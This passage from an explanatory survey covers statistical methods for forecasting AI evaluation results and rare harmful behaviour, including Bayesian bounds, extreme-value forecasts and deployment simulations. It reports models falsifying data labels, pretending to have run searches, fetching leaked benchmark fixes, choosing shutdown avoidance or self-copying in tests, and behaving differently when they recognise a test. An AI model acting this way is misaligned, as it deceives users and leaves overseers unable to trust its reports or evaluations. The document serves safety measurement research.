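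AIPW reduced the plain average's error by 30% for similar models but by only 13% for stronger ones, and by only 2% for stronger ones when 200 items were used. Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly every method, including AIPW, tended to have larger errors for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of the earlier models. In their averaged results for similar models, the best regression was off by 2.7 points with 50 items and the plain average by 3.3 with 100, which contradicts their claim that a plain average with twice as many items beats all the other methods even for these models.

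The second experiment is harder than most real evaluations because it leaves out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%, while a developer testing a new model usually has results from its closest predecessors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* sorted 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third. Predictions were more accurate when the training data came from the middle third than from the oldest third. Adding recent results to the collection should therefore reduce the problem, though a large jump in ability could still cause it.

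*HSPR* could be vulnerable to such a jump. No earlier agent had solved about 37% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the new agents in the experiments solved only about 2% of those. The method learned to avoid these tasks, which made up 0.02% of its runs on Pro. If a much stronger agent solved 30% of them, its score on the full benchmark would be about 10 points higher than if it solved 2%, and the method would have almost no direct evidence of this. It might still raise its forecast after unusually good results on other tasks, but the experiments didn't include an agent that strong.

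An evaluator can guard against this by also running a random sample of tasks. If a new model passes 85% of 50 random tasks, the standard error is about 5 points. A learned forecast of 65% would be four standard errors below that result, so the evaluator should trust the sample.

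## What can be predicted about rare harmful behaviour from a limited test?

A random sample of 50 tasks can show that a forecast is 20 points too low, but it will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. At that scale, events that testers have almost no chance of seeing will occur in public use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes.

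### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the use it expects, and finds no harmful response. If the system's failure rate is θ and the results are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when θ is 0.3%, so a system with a higher rate would have failed at least once more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3 in 1,000. For n clean tests it is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. A uniform prior leads to the same bound, since 95% of the Beta(1, 1001) posterior lies below 0.3%. (The 0.4% mentioned earlier for 1,000 attempts was the upper end of a two-sided interval.)

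The rule also shows how large a test must be to reveal a given behaviour. In 100,000 responses, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

To turn the clean test into a prediction, the analyst averages the chance of m further clean uses over the posterior:

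P(no failure in m uses | 1,000 clean tests) = ∫ (1 − θ)ᵐ · 1001(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰ dθ = 1001/(1001 + m)

The probability of no failures is one half over the next 1,000 uses, 9% over the next 10,000 and 0.1% over the next million. The analyst should expect about 1,000 failures in those million uses. Under this prior, a developer who wanted a 95% chance of a million uses without a failure would first need 19 million tests without one.

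OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a larger test with no failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, but in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on Astra's falsification rate with that explanation is about 1 in 6,700. Under a uniform prior on that rate, the chance of no falsification in another 20,000 runs is still only about 50%.

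These calculations assume independent prompts and a perfect grader. If the prompts overlap as much as in Llewellyn and colleagues' most extreme case, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 180 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. If the grader also misses half of all harmful responses, that higher bound doubles.

### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior treats a failure rate of 70% as no less plausible than one of 0.001%, which few developers would believe about their own system. Other priors give very different forecasts after the same 1,000 clean tests:

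| Prior for the failure rate | No failure in next 1,000 uses | Next 10,000 | Next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Half on "never fails", half uniform | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Half on "fails once in 100,000 uses", half uniform | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |

The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, or Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates close to 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. With it, the probability of no failure in the next m trials after n clean tests is about √(n/(n + m)), which falls more slowly as m grows than it would under the uniform prior.

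If half the prior probability is on "never fails", the clean test makes that hypothesis seem almost certain. A system that never fails is certain to pass, while the uniform half of the prior gave a clean test a probability of only 1/1001. The posterior probability of "never fails" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.999, and the forecast probability of no failures stays above 0.999 however long the system is in use.

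But the same reasoning applies to a failure rate of one in 100,000. A system with that rate has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so the posterior probability of that rate also rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Such a system has almost no chance of getting through a million uses without a failure.

An analyst could try to choose between the priors by comparing how probable each made the clean test. That probability was 0.1% under the uniform prior, 1.8% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), and about 50% under each prior with half its weight on a single rate. This counts against the uniform prior. But the two priors whose predictions for the next million uses differ most, "never fails" and "fails once in 100,000 uses", can't be separated this way, because the probabilities they gave the clean test differ by a factor of only 1.01.

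The choice of prior makes little difference when predicting far fewer uses than were tested. For the next ten uses, all four priors give at least a 99% chance of no failure. The choice also matters much less once some failures have occurred. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with Astra before its release and graded any misaligned behaviour by severity. A monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3 or above, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged none at severity 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

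In another 54,218 similar tasks, the expected number of flags at severity 3 or above is 35.0 under a uniform prior and 34.5 under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. For severity 4, the expected numbers are 1.0 and 0.5. The chance of no severity-4 flag in the next million tasks is 5% under the uniform prior and 23% under Beta(0.5, 0.5).

A bound of 3 in 1,000 is the same whether the system will handle a thousand requests or a billion, but to make a prediction, the analyst must state the number of uses. Predictions also show how little a clean test can establish about large-scale use, because forecast probabilities for a million uses can range from 0.00005 to 0.999 on the same data, depending on the prior. A developer who reports only one of these figures should at least state the prior used.

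### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, have long had to predict rare failures from limited tests. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst resulting prediction.

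Suppose an assessor believes that a system has a 50% chance of never failing, and has no view about its failure rate otherwise. After k clean tests, the lowest possible probability of m further clean uses is the minimum, over all failure rates x, of

[½ + ½(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [½ + ½(1 − x)ᵏ]

Here x is the rate to which the worst prior assigns the other half of its probability. If x is high, the clean tests have made it implausible. If x is very low, the system will probably get through the m uses without a failure. The worst value is in between, low enough to remain plausible after the tests and high enough to cause a failure later.

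With 1,000 clean tests and a million future uses, the worst x is about one in 130,000, which gives a prediction of 0.502. The prediction was 0.5 before any tests, so the 1,000 clean results added almost nothing. When the other half of the prior was uniform, the prediction was above 0.999. The developer needs a million clean tests to raise the worst-case prediction to 0.83, and ten million to raise it to 0.97.

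Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives each one a probability. When there have been no failures, the worst prior concentrates the probability of each interval at a single point, as close as the interval allows to a critical rate y\*. This rate and the worst prediction φ\* satisfy

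φ\* = (1 − y\*)ᵐ · (m + k)/k

Their numerical example shows how much an ordinary Bayesian result can depend on the detailed shape of the prior. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. An assessor might instead keep only the probabilities which that prior gives to rates of harmful behaviour below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 clean tests.

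A developer who finds a harmful response might fix the cause and start counting tests again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure, the total number of tests needed for the 99% claim rises to 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 in the worst case. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer who trains a model to resist a newly discovered attack and then repeats the safety test.

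One failure can also reduce the worst-case predicted probability of future success to zero. Suppose the assessor's only stated belief is a 50% chance that the system never fails. A single failure rules out that possibility, and the assessor has no other stated belief that excludes a system that nearly always fails. No number of later successes can then raise the worst-case prediction. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for an additional belief, such as a high probability that the failure rate is below some small value.

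That evidence is harder to find for a language model than for a simple protection system, because engineers can analyse the simple system's code in detail. The claim that a model never fails is also doubtful when the model chooses its words at random. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts that nearly always get a refusal still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. If the assessor instead assigns a 50% chance to a failure rate below one in ten million, the worst-case prediction for a million uses falls from 0.502 to 0.45.

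Test results may also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to such cases, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly. The worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor has to find it again if the number of future uses changes.

A worst-case prediction serves a different purpose from the forecasts in the competition described earlier. It is useful for deciding whether the stated evidence alone justifies a release. It is deliberately cautious, so a proper scoring rule would penalize it if the system turned out to be safe.

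### Forecasting from near misses

So far, each response has counted only as a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from a test with no failures by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. A query that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts is much more worrying than one that never does, but the two look the same in a single clean run.

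Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n future queries from a small sample:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises from −2.2 when p is 0.0001 to 0.37 when p is 0.5.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 should reach the highest of them, and about one in 100 should reach the tenth highest.
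4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. If the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is nearly a straight line for high scores. The researchers assume this pattern and give theoretical reasons to expect it.

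The line means that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the sample came close to that.

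A small change in the sample can greatly alter this forecast. If the one-in-1,000 value had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3%. Fitting a line to ten scores instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but the forecast still depends on very few queries.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method on misuse, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were to give a specific harmful answer or a revealing keyword. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for much larger sets.

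A second group of experiments concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere.

The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

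| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, keyword | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

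The chance of at least one harmful answer is the quantity closest to the earlier predictions, because it is 1 minus the probability of no failure. It can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Some of the misses must therefore have been very large, though they mostly concerned tiny probabilities. Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the method using the normal distribution did so in 72%. Underestimates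 matter because they give developers false reassurance.

The most realistic test measured whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's full answers contained useful instructions. It required at least a million answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would produce such instructions in more than half of its answers.

All these tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they consider only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the widest range tested. The method also gives no prediction interval to show how uncertainty grows over that distance.

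The forecast also depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which the sample can't fully test. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A sample of 1,000 queries would miss that phrase 99% of the time, and the line through the ten highest scores would then reflect only the other queries. The method replaces an assumption about the failure rate with one about the tail's shape. This is an improvement when danger rises gradually from query to query, because near misses then provide evidence about worse cases.

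Later work has built on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Risk estimates from 30% of the queries closely predicted how likely the rest were to include one above various levels of harmfulness. This was a much shorter extrapolation than in the earlier work, since the remaining queries were only about 2.3 times as numerous as the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that the same forecasting method predicts their worst results more accurately, though a predictable agent isn't necessarily safe.

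### Forecast and observed rates after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) compares failure rates forecast before a model's release with the rates observed afterwards. The method starts from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying information. The new model writes its own reply to the user's last message, and another model checks this reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations.

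The researchers compared forecasts with outcomes for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first two were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. By then the model was already in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

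| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across all three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and even a forecast of no change from the previous model would capture most of that variation.

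The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this no-change forecast. They scored both with the logarithmic score, and the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecasts scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. This scoring gives more weight to accuracy on common behaviours. A twofold error on sexual content worsens the score about 24 times as much as a twofold error on extremism, so a few common categories can decide the result.

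The simulation looked better in categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. But the researchers could identify those categories only after release, and selecting them guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. The simulation also had a better average score for predicting GPT-5.4's exact rates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the competing forecast after seeing the outcomes.

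### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Ordinary sampling error can't explain a miss of this size. If the forecast had come from 200,000 simulated replies, it would have been based on three or four cases, and the upper end of a 95% interval would have been only about 5 per 100,000. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real product. Most of the error was already present when Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its real replies. They calculate that without this mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

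Developers should base prediction intervals partly on the errors of past forecasts, since an interval calculated only from the number of flagged replies would be much too narrow. They also need to allow for changes over time. In the typical category, the observed rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings.

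### Failures too rare to simulate

The prior matters again when a simulation contains no cases. Williams and colleagues convert K cases in N replies into a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is the posterior mean under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After 200,000 replies with no cases, the forecast is one in 400,000. A uniform prior would give one in 200,000, and the simulation can't show which forecast is closer to the true rate. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

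The researchers also predicted that any new kind of misalignment would appear in at most about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. An automated audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kinds. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 700,000 replies would normally give an upper bound of about 0.0004%. The researchers' bound is higher because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. At a rate just below 0.003%, a behaviour could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

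A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier could pick out the 0.1% of conversations in which a certain harm is possible. A thousand tests on those conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate among them, and of 3 in a million on the rate across all conversations. Getting the same bound from a random sample would take a million conversations without a failure.

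A similar technique, importance sampling, works on the answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes research that alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original model's probabilities. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a case.

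Any such estimate applies to a particular distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists two main obstacles to measuring severe behaviours: they are rare, and the distribution of prompts has to be stated explicitly. The bound in the classifier example also depends on the classifier catching every dangerous conversation. If it misses half of them, and the model is no more likely to behave harmfully in those than in the ones it catches, the bound doubles to 6 in a million. If harmful behaviour is more likely in the missed conversations, the thousand clean tests provide no useful bound.

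## What happens to the predictions when use differs from the benchmark?

Model A passed 40 of its first 50 tasks, giving a forecast of 31 to 46 passes on 50 new tasks from the same source. Suppose a company instead gives A 50 tasks from its own code. The forecast applies to them only if they are exchangeable with the benchmark's tasks.

If they aren't, A's success rate at the company, θ′, can differ from its rate on the benchmark, θ, and the forecast needs an extra factor:

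p(future | data) = ∫∫ p(future | θ′) p(θ′ | θ) p(θ | data) dθ dθ′

The last factor is the usual posterior distribution. The middle factor describes how the success rate in use relates to the rate on the benchmark. Results from a single benchmark contain no information about this relationship, however many items the benchmark has. Anyone who applies the benchmark forecast unchanged assumes that θ′ equals θ.

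### Leaked items

A model may have been trained on the benchmark's items, but it won't have been trained on a new user's tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked test items in four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after answering a test question, then compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

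Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics). Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell by only 1.5 points.

ERNIE's drop of 16.6 points is the most that the detected leaks could have added to its score, because the model could probably have answered some of those items anyway. It answered about 92% of the leaked items correctly on GSM8K and about 86% of the others, compared with 99% and 97% on OpenBookQA. The leaks may therefore have added only a few points, or ERNIE may also have trained on items that it didn't recite. The same benchmark can't show which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different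 forecasts for new questions.

Altered versions of old tasks provide better evidence. SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark to alter because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recite the original fix or the task text for some of its problems. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the benchmark's code by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some passages without changing what they do. Three models' pass rates on all 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's pass rate fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen for strong signs of leakage.

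The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. The model's pass rate stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks. But with so few passes, the test could have missed a drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes. The same loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five passes, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

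Answers can also leak during the test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let coding agents use the web. In 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

A forecast of a model's scores on a rerun of the same benchmark can be accurate even if the model has memorised some of the answers. A model that has memorised 40 answers will give them again next week, so a predictive check on its scores would not detect the memorisation.

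### Optimising for the benchmark

A developer can raise a score without access to the test items, for instance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes between two anonymous models' answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in the weeks before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

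Each of those two scores had a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies and published the highest score, it would exceed the true value by about 22 points on average, and a rerun would be expected to lose all of that. Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real. But a published maximum isn't exchangeable with the next score, because the developer selected it for being high. A forecaster who could see all 27 scores could correct for this with partial pooling. Chatbot Arena didn't require developers to disclose them. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

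Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and slightly changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may be somewhat harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

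Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests, provides more specific evidence about Kimi. In its work on nine of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, according to an automatic judge. The older Kimi K3 did so on one. Separately, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. Its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions don't give any.

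### Different tools and prompts

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages the conversation. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes a score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A forecast for a rerun of the benchmark holds all of these fixed, but a user may change several at once.

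Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and compared the effect of switching harness with that of a plain rerun. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose result changed was 13% in both cases. But some models scored much better or worse in a particular harness. On the same hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in the OpenCode harness than in mini-SWE-agent. On a larger, easier set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, a deficit linked to OpenCode not continuing answers that hit a length limit.

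Averages can make such exceptions look negligible. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two, although the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in pass/fail results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A 0.3% share can still correspond to a standard deviation of 2.7 points between harnesses, because the variance of a pass/fail result can be as high as 0.25.

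*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging a dinner. The harnesses' average pass rates were all between 42.9% and 45.2%. The published scores can be used to test forecasts for a new harness. For each of the 11 models that ran in all five, one can calculate a 95% prediction interval from its scores in four harnesses, using the method Blackwell and colleagues use for repeated runs, and check whether the fifth score falls inside. Leaving out each harness in turn gives 55 forecasts, and 52 of the intervals contain the actual score. That is very close to 95%, but the check is rough because forecasts for the same model share most of their data.

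The intervals are wide, with a median of about 9 points either side. All three scores that fell outside their intervals were in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 62% and 65% in the other four harnesses, which gives an interval of 60% to 67%, but it scored 53% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra also scored below its interval there, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above its own. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the Claude models, so the harness may suit those models better. If so, a forecaster shouldn't treat the five harnesses as fully exchangeable.

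Harnesses built for different purposes can change results much more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, which is designed for software tasks, and 34% with a general-purpose harness.

The evidence on how wording affects results is mixed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning can make an agent fail. But when Chen and colleagues rewrote only the problem statements, two models' pass rates stayed the same and a third's fell by 2 points. Both findings can be true if new wording makes a model fail some tasks it used to pass and pass others it used to fail. The effect of reasoning effort is easier to predict, since Koc and colleagues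 found that higher effort usually raised pass rates.

### Attackers and test recognition

A model's average score on a benchmark is a forecast for someone who picks similar prompts at random, but attackers search for prompts that work. Suppose a model always refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and always answers the other one. A forecaster would expect about one harmful answer in the next 100 random requests. An attacker who tries each request once will find the one that works within 100 attempts, and can then repeat it and succeed every time. Kher and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench were close to this example.

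An attacker's attempts to break a model aren't exchangeable, because each one depends on what the attacker learned from earlier ones. It is more useful to predict whether a skilled team can break the model within, say, 40 hours. An evaluator could forecast that from several teams' results, though real attackers might have methods that none of the teams know.

A model's behaviour can also differ between tests and real use. Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI and reports from the UK AI Security Institute describe models that sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and in some cases behave differently when they do. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test scenarios and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 tests without a failure, only 100 are then informative about real use, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model recognises every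 test, the results give no bound. To correct for this, the evaluator must know how often the model recognises tests, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### When the score is a poor sign of the harm

Sometimes a forecast accurately predicts a score that doesn't reflect the property the test is meant to measure. Researchers call that property, such as coding ability or safety, the construct. A test has construct validity if differences in the construct cause differences in scores. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that larger benchmarks and tighter intervals only give a more precise estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of item. They don't help if that performance fails to reflect the construct.

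In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose their tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, but adding error bars to the rest wouldn't have fixed weak definitions.

SWE-bench shows that a benchmark's scores can be predictable even when their validity is doubtful. *HSPR* predicted agents' scores on the Verified and Pro versions to within about 2 points on average. Yet when OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name always fails. OpenAI recommended that developers switch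 to SWE-bench Pro, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its later audit of Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then frontier models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks, so at least a tenth of all the tasks were both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch.

A benchmark score can also understate how well an agent will do in use. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner and name the files that support its choice. Only 28.6% of 531 attempts passed, although 522 picked the right restaurant. The 28.6% is a sensible forecast of the pass rate if more attempts are marked the same way, but someone who only needs the choice of restaurant should expect the right one about 98% of the time.

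For safety, the reverse error matters more. A forecast that a model will refuse 98% of a benchmark's harmful requests may be exactly right, but the harm depends on how much the answers to the other 2% would help someone who acts on them. Unlike a "safety score" of 98%, a forecast of refusals at least makes it clear that the evaluator measured refusals.

### Forecasting a new benchmark

With results from several benchmarks, a forecaster can estimate how much a system's score varies among them. The log-odds, or logit, scale is convenient for this because it has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a system's logit scores on many benchmarks have a mean of 1.5, which corresponds to 82%, and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are roughly normal and the new benchmark is exchangeable with the old ones, the system's logit score on it has a 95% range of 1.5 ± 1.96, or −0.46 to 3.46, which corresponds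 to 39% to 97%.

Adding items to the old benchmarks hardly narrows it. With k benchmarks of n items each, and a standard deviation τ between benchmarks, the variance of the forecast is approximately

τ² + [τ² + 1/(n · p(1 − p))]/k

The first term accounts for the new benchmark's difference from the average. The second is the uncertainty about the average, and only a small part of it depends on n. For ten benchmarks of 100 items, the total is 1.107. Increasing each to 10,000 items lowers the total to 1.100, so 99,000 extra items make the interval about 0.3% narrower.

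This formula takes τ as known, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the differences between benchmarks, which is impossible with only one. A high score on a single benchmark could mean that the system is good at everything or that this benchmark happens to suit it, and more items of the same kind can't distinguish the two. With a handful of benchmarks, the estimate of τ is so uncertain that the range becomes much wider. The table assumes an observed mean of 1.5 and an observed standard deviation of 1 in every row, and uses Student's t distribution, as for repeated runs.

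| Number of old benchmarks | 95% range for a new one |
|---|---|
| 1 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 0% to 100% |
| 3 | 3% to 99.8% |
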